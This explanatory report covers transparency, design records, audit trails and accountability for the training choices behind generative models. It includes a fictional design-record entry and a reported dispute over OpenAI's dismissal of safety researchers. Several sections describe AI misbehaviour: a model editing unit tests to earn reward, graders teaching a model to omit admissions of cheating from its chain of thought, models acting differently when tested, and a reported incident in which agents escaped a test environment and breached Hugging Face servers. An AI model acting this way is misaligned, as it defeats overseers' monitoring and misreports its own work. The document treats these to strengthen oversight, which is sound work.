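# Transparency and accountability for the design and training choices behind generative models

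## Design choices in building a generative model and why outsiders ask about them

A generative model, such as those behind ChatGPT and other chat assistants, is a trained computer model that produces text, images, audio, video or code. Before releasing one, the developer decides what kind of network to build, what it should learn to do, in what order to train it and how to score its attempts. People outside the company are affected by these decisions but usually know little about them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence written for policymakers, describes a few developers as highly open but finds that the public and policymakers have limited knowledge of how companies build most advanced models.

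### How a developer builds a model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A neural network passes numbers through a stack of layers, and each connection between one layer and the next has a strength, called a weight or parameter, which training adjusts. A model's architecture is the type of network it uses, the number and width of its layers, and the way information flows through them.

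In a text model, software first cuts the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token becomes a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the model's width. Every layer revises the lists, using a mechanism called attention to bring in information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again.

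Pretraining is the first and largest training stage. The developer feeds the model a huge body of text and applies an objective, the quantity that training tries to push down or up. For language models the objective is usually next-token prediction. If the model gave probability p to the token that really came next, its loss at that point is −log p: about 0.7 when p is one half, about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. An optimisation algorithm then nudges all the weights in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this for weeks or months. (Image generators often train on a different objective, such as removing noise from a corrupted picture.)

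Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but, as Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains, does not yet follow instructions or behave like an assistant. It learns to do so in the later stages, together called post-training. Verma's practitioner's handbook, *What Broke & Why* (2026), sorts post-training methods by what the model learns from. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. Preference tuning relies on a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards replaces that second model with a program, such as a unit test or an exact-match check on a sum.

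In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes several attempts at a task, and a grader, which may be a program or another model, scores each one. In one common family of methods, the algorithm compares each score with the group's average. Say two of four attempts at a coding problem pass the test and score 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.5, so training makes the text of the two passing attempts more likely and the text of the failures less likely. If all four fail, every score equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that task. Training optimizes only the score, which can diverge from what the developer wanted. Verma reports a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

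Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train for this because it improves results on hard problems in mathematics and code. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, with separate versions made from the same base, including a Think model that reasons at length and an Instruct model that answers directly and faster. People can also inspect a chain of thought. Its monitorability is how well a reader can tell from it what the model is doing and why. Training can damage monitorability, for instance if a grader scores the reasoning along with the answer, whether deliberately or by accident.

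### An example model

An invented model, called "the example model" from here on, makes the quantities easier to follow. It is a dense transformer, which uses all its parameters to process each token, whereas a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them. It has 70 billion parameters, 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Its developer pretrains it on 15 trillion tokens and then runs RL on one million episodes, each of which is one attempt at a task from prompt to score. The architecture copies the 70-billion-parameter model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. The RL stage is invented; Meta's team preferred simpler post-training methods.

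These figures constrain one another. A dense transformer has roughly 12 × layers × width² parameters, or about 64 billion for the example model. The tables that translate between tokens and numbers add about 2 billion, and the details of each layer account for the rest. The rule also fits GPT-3, the OpenAI model that *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced. Its 96 layers of width 12,288 give 174 billion parameters, against a published 175 billion. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), which gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the example model. For Meta's largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure Meta published.

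A reader with three or four disclosed numbers can therefore catch a gross misstatement in a fifth, but this arithmetic doesn't help with the million episodes. Assuming 5,000 tokens each, the episodes amount to 5 billion tokens, one three-thousandth of the pretraining total, and a reader could not work out from the totals what the grader rewarded.

### Where the algorithm stage begins and ends

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides development into six steps: collecting data, pretraining, post-training, building the model into a product, releasing it, and monitoring and updating it. In the algorithm stage, developers choose and implement the architecture, objectives, training stages and reward schemes. They do this after scraping and cleaning web pages and before adding a chat window, a search tool or a filter on harmful requests.

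The line between decisions about data and decisions about post-training is blurred in practice, and synthetic data (text produced by a model or simulation) is one reason. Ettinger and colleagues trained their base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on another 100 billion in a "midtraining" stage. They deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning in the midtraining data to prepare the model for post-training. This choice of data starts teaching the model to reason before the stage officially meant for that.

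Distillation raises the same difficulty. A developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. The teacher's outputs are a dataset, but they also act as an objective because they determine what the student should imitate. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores how much AI companies disclose, counts sources of synthetic data under data but the identity of a teacher model under the properties of the model. It is more useful to classify a decision by what it settles. Choosing a teacher, or writing reasoning for the model to copy, settles what the model should imitate, so it belongs to the algorithm stage.

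Outsiders sometimes need a fact about the data to judge a claim about the algorithm. Ettinger and colleagues point to experiments in which spurious rewards worked as well as true ones when the earlier training data already contained the test problems. A reader who knew only the reward scheme would have credited it with a gain it did not produce. A description that was accurate at launch can also go out of date, because developers go on fine-tuning models after release.

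### What the choices change for people outside

Developers mostly give engineering reasons for their choices, when they give any. Meta's team chose a dense network over a mixture of experts to keep training stable, and avoided more complex RL algorithms, which it considered less stable and harder to scale. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) justifies program-based grading by saying that every training prompt had an unambiguous check, so the team did not need a learned judge whose noise might overwhelm the signal. These reasons are sensible, but the decisions also affect people who had no part in making them.

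| Design choice | What it can change for people outside the company | Would testing the finished model reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dense network or mixture of experts | Cost, speed and the hardware a customer needs to run the model | Yes, if the developer releases the weights; otherwise price and speed give only hints |
| Layers, width and parameters | Capability, and the cost and energy of each answer | Anyone can count them in released weights; without the weights, outsiders mostly estimate |
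| Vocabulary | How many tokens, and so how much money, a sentence costs in each language | Largely, since customers can count the tokens they pay for |
| Pretraining objective and number of tokens | Breadth of knowledge; energy used in training | The objective roughly; the number of tokens no |
| Order and content of training stages | Whether safe behaviour survives a customer's own fine-tuning | Tests show the behaviour but not which stage produced it |
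| Teacher model, if there was one | Errors and habits that the student takes over | Sometimes, through a resemblance between outputs |
| Source of preference judgements | Tone, refusals, handling of contested subjects | Tests show the tendency but not the instructions behind it |
| RL tasks and grader | Whether the model does the work or only earns the score | Only if a test happens to trigger the shortcut |
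| Whether a grader scored the chain of thought | How far a reader can rely on the reasoning as evidence | Hardly at all |
| Reasoning first or answering directly | Waiting time, price, whether there is any reasoning to read | Yes, though a provider may hide the reasoning itself |

Outsiders can answer most questions about a model's architecture from its released weights, but almost none about the rewards used to train it. Suppose the example model passed a coding test by editing the test in 20,000 of its training episodes (2%), and the grader scored those attempts as successes. The model would score slightly lower on a benchmark whose tests it couldn't edit, but the score wouldn't show why. A customer who used the model on a real codebase might discover the behavior much later.

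More testing would help, but only up to a point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which results before release often overstate how well a system performs in real use. Some models can also now distinguish a test from real deployment and change their behaviour accordingly, according to the report's press release (carried by AAP as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*). For such a model, knowing what the grader rewarded during training provides evidence that no amount of ordinary testing can replace.

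### A short history of disclosure

Outsiders could once read much of this in research papers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* gave the layers, width, batch size and learning rate of eight GPT-3 models, and said that each was trained on 300 billion tokens. *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* (2021) used those dimensions to build models of matching design. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) had proposed a short standard document to accompany each model, with a single line for training algorithms and parameters. In March 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described GPT-4 as a transformer that learned to predict the next token and then went through RL from human feedback, but gave "no further details about the architecture (including model size)", the hardware, the compute or the training method, citing competition and safety. Other leading developers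 have since become similarly reticent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that 80 of 95 notable models from 2025 came without training code, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had withheld parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for several of their largest models. The average score in Wan and colleagues' transparency index rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, though they rewrote the questions and added companies for the last edition, so the fall is probably not all due to greater secrecy. There are exceptions, such as the Olmo 3 team, which released its data, code and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) as well as the final models.

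### Transparency, accountability and verification

People who ask for more openness may want different things. Suppose the example model's developer says that no grader scored the chain of thought during the million episodes.

A developer is transparent about a design choice when it makes information about that choice available to those who want it, for example by publishing a statement. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation*, distinguish transparency from documentation, since a company can keep complete internal files and show them to nobody.

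Accountability means that someone must answer for the choice. Much of the literature starts from a definition by the political scientist Mark Bovens, which *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (2024) quotes: an actor has "an obligation to explain and to justify his or her conduct" to a forum, which can ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose consequences. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications that use language models, lists five elements (actor, forum, standards, process and implications) and holds that an accountability relation exists only when all five are present. For the example model, the actor might be the head of post-training, the forum a safety committee, and the standard a written rule that graders see only final answers. The committee would also need a procedure for calling that person in and the power to halt a release. Identifying the actor is often the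 hard part because dozens of people may have worked on the reward scheme. Scholars of accountability call this the problem of many hands.

Verification means that someone other than the developer can check the claim. Here, that person would need the grader's code, the logs of the run, and some assurance that both are genuine.

Any of the three can exist without the others. A company can publish the statement about its grader even if nobody answers for it or can check it. A regulator can question the head of post-training in confidence without the public learning anything. Anyone who downloads released weights can count 80 layers even if the developer never mentioned the number. Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, who have spent years designing such documents, write in *The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency* (2024) that documentation is "necessary but not sufficient for accountability".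 That seems right, especially for reward schemes, where a written description is often all an outsider gets.

### Who is asking

The public, including the journalists and academics who inform it, has to rely on what companies publish. It tends to ask broad questions, such as what a company trained its model to do and whether any evidence supports the company's safety claims.

Customers who build products on a model have narrower needs. Winecoff and Bogen explain that documentation helps these firms decide what to test for themselves, and warn that protections against harmful output may fail once somebody fine-tunes the model again. A hospital software company adapting the example model to its own records would therefore want to know at which stage of training the developer taught the model to refuse requests, but would have little use for the learning rate.

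Regulators want to judge whether the developer managed its risks and followed the law. Documentation that meets their needs will probably serve customers poorly. Winecoff and Bogen expect the technical documentation required by the EU's AI Act to lack the practical detail that firms need to build a model into their software.

Auditors are independent specialists who examine what the company keeps confidential and report a conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing as third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, plus an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, with secure access to non-public information. That access can include training processes, records of how the company allocated its compute, and interviews with staff. The paper argues that publication alone is not enough, because companies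 have legitimate reasons to keep many of the details secret and because reading them takes expertise. Several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI systems or promote such assessments, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the argument still holds for a claim like the one about the grader. Few members of the public could make sense of the logs from a million episodes, and a developer has good commercial reasons not to post them. An auditor could read them on the company's premises and tell customers, investors and insurers whether the claim was true.

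## Recording design decisions and deciding who answers for them

A design record is a developer's internal log of its design and training decisions. It records what the team chose and why, what it rejected, and who approved the decision. An auditor of the example model has to rely on what the developer wrote down, because the head of post-training may have left and the engineer who changed a grader may not have told anyone.

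Makers of medical devices already keep similar records. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues trace the practice to disasters with devices such as infusion pumps. US federal law requires manufacturers to follow "design controls" and keep a design history file. The file covers every stage of development, from first requirements to later changes, and includes a hazard analysis that the manufacturer must keep up to date. The level of control a device needs depends on its intended use, with tongue depressors in the lowest risk class and deep brain implants in the highest.

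### What goes into an entry

Before a training run, the team should write down the choice, the reason for it, the alternatives it rejected, the small-scale experiments it relied on, the side effects it expects and the name of the person who approved it. During the run, it should add each change with a time and a name. Afterwards, it should compare what happened with what it expected. The entries written before the run are the most valuable, because the results can prove their predictions wrong. The rejected alternatives also show whether the developer knew of a safer option and passed it over.

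In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) derives ten questions that any decision record must answer, using examples such as image releases and clinical-trial registries. A careful engineer would think of most of them but might miss three: what the decision does not establish, what must stay true for it to hold, and where someone can challenge it. The following entry for the fictional example model covers those three as well.

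| Field | Entry D-047: may graders see the chain of thought? |
|---|---|
| Date | 3 March, eleven days before the RL run |
| Decision | No. Graders receive the task and the final answer. For coding tasks they also receive the changed files and the test results. |
| Why the question was open | Our training standard requires "readable reasoning" but does not mention graders. |
| Reason | If a grader scores the reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that pleases the grader. We want to use the reasoning to catch cheating. |
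| Rejected alternatives | (a) Let the grader penalise any stated intention to cheat. This may teach the model to cheat without stating it. (b) Let the grader score style in 5% of episodes. Small benefit, same risk. |
| Experiments relied on | Two runs of an 8-billion-parameter model, 20,000 episodes each. With alternative (a), the model edited tests in 9% of late episodes and mentioned it in one in ten of those. With answers only, it edited tests in 11% and mentioned it in seven in ten. One run per setting, so weak evidence. |
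| Expected side effects | Longer, messier reasoning, about 10% more tokens per episode. Graders will miss some cheating that the reasoning would have revealed. |
| What this does not establish | That the reasoning is an honest account of what the model does. |
| Depends on | The software that splits reasoning from answer; grader settings, version 212 |
| Owner | Head of post-training |
| Approver | Safety committee, four votes to one. The dissenting member wanted (a) for coding tasks; note attached. |
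| Challenge | Any employee may ask internal audit to compare this entry with the grader code. |
| Reopen if | A monitor reading the reasoning catches fewer than half of our planted cheats at any checkpoint. |
| Amendment, 2 April | From episode 412,001 to 436,000, a new check for mixed languages read the whole output, including the reasoning, and its score counted towards the reward. The duty engineer found this. The owner removed the check, told the committee the same day and kept the checkpoints from before and after. We did not restart the run. |
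| Closing note, 20 May | Reasoning grew by 14%, more than we expected. The monitor caught 61% of planted cheats at the final checkpoint. |

The amendment matters most to outsiders. The developer's claim that no grader scored the chain of thought was accurate as a plan, but it is false for 24,000 of the million episodes. The amendment lets the company correct its public statement, which the press office would otherwise keep repeating in good faith. The mistake is also easy to make. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that DeepSeek rewarded consistent language in the chain of thought when training its R1 model because readers found mixed languages hard to follow. An engineer could copy that sensible idea without noticing that it broke rule D-047.

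### Making the record hard to alter

Three ordinary engineering tools make it difficult to tidy up such an entry later.

Engineers keep the settings for a run in text files under version control, using software such as Git that stores every past version with its author and time. Entry D-047 cites version 212 of the grader settings. One line in that version lists what the grader receives, so a reader can compare the decision with the instruction the computers followed.

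Code and checkpoints get a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. The common SHA-256 function turns a file of any size into 64 characters. A checkpoint of the example model takes up about 140 gigabytes (70 billion parameters at two bytes each), and changing a single weight would produce a different hash. If the team records the hash when it saves the checkpoint, the hash of any checkpoint swapped in later won't match the record.

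The log itself can form a chain. The software computes the hash of each new entry from the text of that entry together with the previous hash:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ entryₙ)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of text. Anyone who rewrites entry 47 changes its hash and every hash after it. But a company that controls the whole log could recompute the chain from entry 47 onward. To rule that out, it has to give the latest hash to an outside party at regular intervals, perhaps an auditor or a commercial time-stamping service. The hash is a string of 64 characters that reveals nothing about the log's contents.

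A chain of this kind proves that the text has not changed since a certain date, but it can't prove that the text was true or that the team logged everything it did. Checking that requires a separate comparison of the log with the training run.

### Proposals for keeping records

Raji and her colleagues, most of them then at Google, borrowed from medicine, aerospace and finance to design a five-stage internal audit called SMACTR (scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection). People outside the engineering team carry it out before launch.

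In the scoping stage, the auditors read the product team's requirements and the company's stated principles. They write an ethical review of the intended use and an assessment of its social impact, and interact with the system as little as possible. In mapping, they work out who contributed what, interview those people and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a standard safety engineering exercise that lists the ways a design could fail and the consequences of each to help decide what to test first. In artifact collection, they gather the documents the engineers should have produced, such as model cards, and note which are missing. During testing, they try to make the system fail and rank the risks they find. In reflection, they compare the results with the principles from the first stage, agree on repairs with the engineers, and put everything into a design history file with a summary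 report.

Raji and colleagues try this on two invented clients, one that wants a tool for screening child abuse cases and another that wants a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile. This is harder to do for generative models. Both clients have a definite use in mind, whereas a general chat model has thousands of uses, and the developer settles its reward scheme before knowing most of them. Auditors of the example model would probably do better to scope the audit around the RL run.

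*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to addressing the grader question. In a Reward Report, designers state what they want a system to optimise, how they measure it, which failures they foresee and what would make them revise the report. They add a dated entry whenever they change the system, because a system that learns from feedback can drift away from its first description. Most of D-047 would fit in such a report. *Method Cards for Prescriptive Machine-Learning Transparency* (Adkins, Alsallakh and colleagues at Meta, 2022) proposes a document for engineers who want to reproduce or adapt a model. A method card lists the steps to follow, the choices that matter and what to watch for. It would include the instruction to strip out the reasoning before grading, but it has no natural place to record that this team failed to do so for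 24,000 episodes.

The most recent proposal, *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), deals with that kind of event. It defines an audit trail as a chronological record that links technical events to the decisions behind them and is hard to alter unnoticed. Developers already use tracking software that logs settings and results, but it usually omits who approved a change and on what conditions. Ojewale and colleagues want approvals and waivers logged in the same place and format as settings and results. In pretraining, the developer would log the permission to start a large run, any exception for a particular data source, and the decision to release a version. Later, it would log how it gathered human feedback, the reward models it built from that feedback, and the runs that used them.

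They motivate the idea with two invented accidents. In one, a bank's mortgage assistant steers a customer to an unsuitable product, and in the other, a clinical note-writer may have contributed to missed follow-up care. In both, investigators have to search tracking tools, configuration files and email threads to work out which version was running. They have also published a small Python library that adds the logging to existing software, which shows that the approach can be built, though the library can't ensure that the reasons people give for waivers are honest.

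For the example model, an automatic trail would have recorded the new language check and its lack of sign-off as soon as an engineer switched it on, but not why that mattered. A developer could sensibly let software keep the trail and have people write something like a Reward Report for the few dozen choices that shape the model's behaviour.

### What published training logbooks reveal

A few developers of open models have let outsiders read their working notes. In 2022 Meta released a logbook of more than a hundred pages with OPT-175B, a language model about the size of GPT-3. In the accompanying paper, *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues count at least 35 manual restarts in two months and more than 100 machines they had to replace. When the loss rose suddenly, the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights.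 They once tried a simpler optimisation algorithm, saw progress stall and switched back. The learning-rate schedule was therefore partly a series of repairs, which a reader could not tell from the single neat schedule in a typical model card.

BigScience, an open collaboration of researchers, kept a public chronicle while training BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, in the same year. The BLOOM paper records one trade-off in the model's design. The team added an extra normalisation layer, a step that rescales the numbers, near the input of the network. Experiments on smaller models had shown that this made them somewhat worse at tasks they had seen no examples of. But the layer had stabilised an earlier trial with 104 billion parameters, so the team accepted the loss. They later pointed out that the trial had used a number format more prone to instability than the final run's, so the layer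 may not have been necessary. Someone examining only the finished weights could find the layer but could not tell that the team had doubts about it.

The Allen Institute for AI has published training metrics and intermediate checkpoints for its OLMo models since 2024. While preparing OLMo 2, its researchers traced some sudden jumps in loss to documents containing long runs of repeated text and filtered those documents out. An outsider with the checkpoints and data could repeat that diagnosis.

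Nearly all of this concerns how to keep a pretraining run going. Pretraining has a single, simple objective, so the logs contain little debate about what to reward. Outsiders would most want to see that kind of debate in a closed developer's records.

### How records fail

The OPT and BLOOM teams recorded problems as they happened. A record written afterwards is much weaker evidence, even if it is accurate, because a reader can't tell it from a rationalisation. Brandes takes this point from American administrative law, in which courts judge an agency on the reasons it gave when it acted and distrust reasons it gives later. One of his automatic checks therefore flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision. But readers have only the author's word for the timestamp, which is another reason to deposit hashes outside the company.

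Design records are probably vague more often than they are late. "We take care to keep the model's reasoning readable" can't be false, whatever the graders saw. An auditor could check "No grader receives the chain of thought" and would know which file to open. Forms don't solve the problem. Brandes made 164 copies of three fictional records, introduced one defect into each copy, and ran them through the validator for a record format of his own. It rejected all 51 copies that were missing a required section and accepted the other 113, including those in which the section was present but an answer was blank. He then looked at 25 real explanations that online platforms had filed under EU law for removing or restricting content. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule that the platform cited. The sample is small, and a language model did the grading, with Brandes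 checking it.

Stricter checks for empty fields and contradictions would catch many of those defects, but they would still accept a false record. Brandes cites a survey by Chappidi and colleagues of 100 practitioners on record-keeping for accountability. Most of those who had noticed a change in their organisation thought it was for the better, but some described colleagues who falsified records or adjusted their timing. To catch this, an auditor needs evidence from outside the record, such as the grader's own logs or an interview with the duty engineer.

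Then there is the entry whose owner is "the post-training team", which brings back the problem of many hands.

### Who answers for a decision

The simplest remedy is to put one person's name in the owner field. That person need not have made the choice alone, but must be able to explain it and must be told about every departure from it. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, start with a responsibility matrix, a grid that shows how responsible each group is at each stage of a system's life. An outside reviewer then interviews each group to find out whether it did its part. They tried the method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and asked six experts for their views. This is early evidence from systems much simpler than a frontier model, but the interviews are useful because they check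 the grid against what people remember doing.

An owner who wants to launch is badly placed to judge the risks of launching. Banks and other regulated firms therefore separate these roles. One group makes the decisions, a separately managed risk team questions them, and internal auditors check whether both are doing their jobs. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models (2025) divides responsibility for serious risks similarly. Raji and colleagues note that internal auditors in finance typically have unrestricted access to the people and records they need. Jonas Schuett argues in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024) that AI companies should also have an internal audit team, and that it should report directly to the board because executives may not pass on bad news about their own work.

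The leading developers have some of these arrangements, mostly for decisions about release:

- **OpenAI** has a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff. Under the company's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the group reviews evidence on dangerous capabilities and safeguards and makes recommendations to management, while the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. A more recent letter by three former employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, also names a Mission Advisory Council among the bodies responsible for overseeing safety.
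- **Anthropic** has a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose approval the company's 2025 policy required alongside the chief executive's before it released a more dangerous class of model. An internal Alignment Stress-Testing team writes critical reviews of the company's own risk assessments. In October 2025 Anthropic published one of these beside the report it criticised, together with a review by the outside evaluator METR.
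- **Google DeepMind** gives review of its most serious risks to internal councils, including one for AGI safety.
- **xAI** stated in its August 2025 framework that it intended to assign a named "risk owner" to areas such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

These companies have published much less about internal audit, and even less about who approves a reward scheme. A committee that meets before launch to assess whether a model could help someone build a weapon may never learn that a grader saw the model's reasoning during training. Anthropic's stress-testing team is the closest example on this list to a formal body for recording disagreement. Its members are Anthropic employees, so its independence depends on how the company treats people who deliver unwelcome reviews.

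### Protection for staff who report a mismatch

Suppose an engineer on the example model finds that someone has deleted the April amendment. Outsiders would have no way of knowing, so exposing the deletion depends largely on whether the engineer can safely report it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the largest models from punishing certain employees who report a problem or silencing them by contract. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act, which among other things forbids materially false statements about managing such risks. The act protects reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with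 the power to investigate. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who reported monthly updates, and brief their officers and directors every quarter.

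These protections probably would not cover the engineer in the example. The act applies to developers who have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model, about sixteen times what the example model's pretraining took. Even at a larger company, it protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which may not include someone who maintains graders. A missing amendment about the chain of thought is also not obviously a catastrophic danger, although it might make a public safety statement false. California's older whistleblower law covers employees generally, but only when they report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law, and it is usually legal for a company to depart from its own design record.

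Whistleblowers therefore have to rely heavily on company policy. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers to have published its whistleblowing policy in full.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who was a programme manager. Korbak had been looking into why the chain of thought had become harder to monitor in the company's Astra-class models, and Balesni also worked on monitorability. Both had helped investigate an incident, disclosed by OpenAI in July, in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR,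 which the company had asked to examine the incident independently.

OpenAI says the three researchers broke its rules on confidential information. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that an investigation confirmed this and uncovered a pattern of misconduct. A week later the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It has not published specifics. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, writes that the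 company reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research.

The researchers reject this. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, published on 8 October, Korbak and colleagues deny being the source of a press article about supposed new, less monitorable architectures, and point out that the article harmed their work on limiting such designs. They write that they dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required, that the rules for the Hugging Face investigation were still taking shape as they worked, and that Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports Korbak as saying that OpenAI explained his dismissal only verbally and attributed it to how he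 had communicated with METR. Wang says the stated reason was access to an executive's email. According to the letter, OpenAI had granted that access for recruiting, and its IT department failed to remove it on request. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI told Forlini that there had been several clear violations of its policies and did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

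Outsiders cannot settle this dispute from the published evidence. A developer is entitled to protect its architectures, and an employee who shared them without permission would have broken a reasonable rule. But whichever account is right, the researchers' complaint that they could not tell what was allowed deserves an answer. They ask OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. A written rule, and written reasons that each dismissed employee could contest, would have left less room for rumour. California's act would not supply such a rule, because its list of protected recipients does not include outside evaluators or independent researchers.

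On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a firing offence. They also cited a *New York Times* report that, months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

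### Does record-keeping slow research?

That reply is the usual objection to everything in this section, and it has some merit. Raji and colleagues concede that the industries they borrowed from work in a more orderly sequence, from requirements to testing, while AI teams change direction every few days. Having to convene a committee for each experiment would discourage researchers from running experiments.

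Writing the entries costs little compared with training the model. Suppose the example model involves 150 decisions worth recording, at 45 minutes each. The entries would take about 113 hours, or three weeks of one person's time. If the developer pretrains on 8,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the run lasts about 23 days, and at two dollars per chip-hour each day costs around $380,000. If one entry keeps a second team from repeating a mistake that wasted a day of training, it saves more than all 150 cost to write.

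Waiting for approval delays work more than writing a record does, so medical-device classes, which match oversight to risk, are a helpful model. Most changes in a training run are low-risk, like a tongue depressor, and software can log them automatically. A signature should be required beforehand only for what the graders reward, what they can read, which teacher model the developer uses, and any change to the stage that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. In an emergency, the owner can act first and report within a day, as the owner of D-047 did.

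Lawyers worry that a candid note about a rejected alternative could turn up in a lawsuit, and that a full design record would be valuable to a competitor or a spy. A company can limit who reads the record, but it can't remove either risk, and some companies will respond by writing less. Lack of time is a weaker excuse, since Meta's engineers kept up the OPT-175B logbook through repeated training restarts.

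## Checking that a training run followed its stated design

The developer of the example model decided to keep the chain of thought hidden from its graders, broke that rule for 24,000 episodes, and found out because a duty engineer happened to notice. Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar mistake in real training runs, on a larger scale. Both meant to hide their models' reasoning from graders, accidentally exposed it while training models they released, and disclosed the error. These are the best-documented cases of developers describing their training sincerely but incorrectly.

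### How a grader can teach a model to keep quiet

Suppose the example model makes four attempts at a coding problem and edits the test file in every one, so all four pass. In two of them, it writes in its reasoning that it is going to change the test. A grader that receives only the answer and the test result gives all four the same score, 1, so the model learns nothing from the task. A grader that also receives the reasoning may notice the two attempts that mention the edit and score them 0. Training then makes the other two attempts more likely. After enough episodes like this, the model cheats at least as often as before and mentions it less.

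A general instruction to reward honest work would be enough to make a grader mark down a stated plan to cheat, even if nobody intended that.

Losing a model's admissions of cheating matters because they help monitors catch it. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) describes using GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, to read the chain of thought of a more advanced model during its training. GPT-4o caught reward hacking (earning the score without doing the task properly) much better than a monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs. Once a model has learned not to mention its cheating, reading its chain of thought gives a monitor little advantage. This change is also hard to detect, because the reasoning of a model that cheats without mentioning it can look as clean as that of a model that doesn't cheat.

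### The incidents at Anthropic

In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) amended the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a public document about the model and its tests, to clarify that it still did not train on the chain of thought. Two months later, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported an exception. A technical error had let the reasoning affect the reward signal in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. These episodes came disproportionately from later in training, and in all of them a simulated user asked for a long report on a subject related to misuse.

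A companion document on the same model, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, still stated without qualification that the company does not train models in ways that directly encourage their reasoning to look any particular way. The report used this claim to support an argument that Opus 4.6 could not work through complicated sabotage without some of the thinking appearing in what it wrote.

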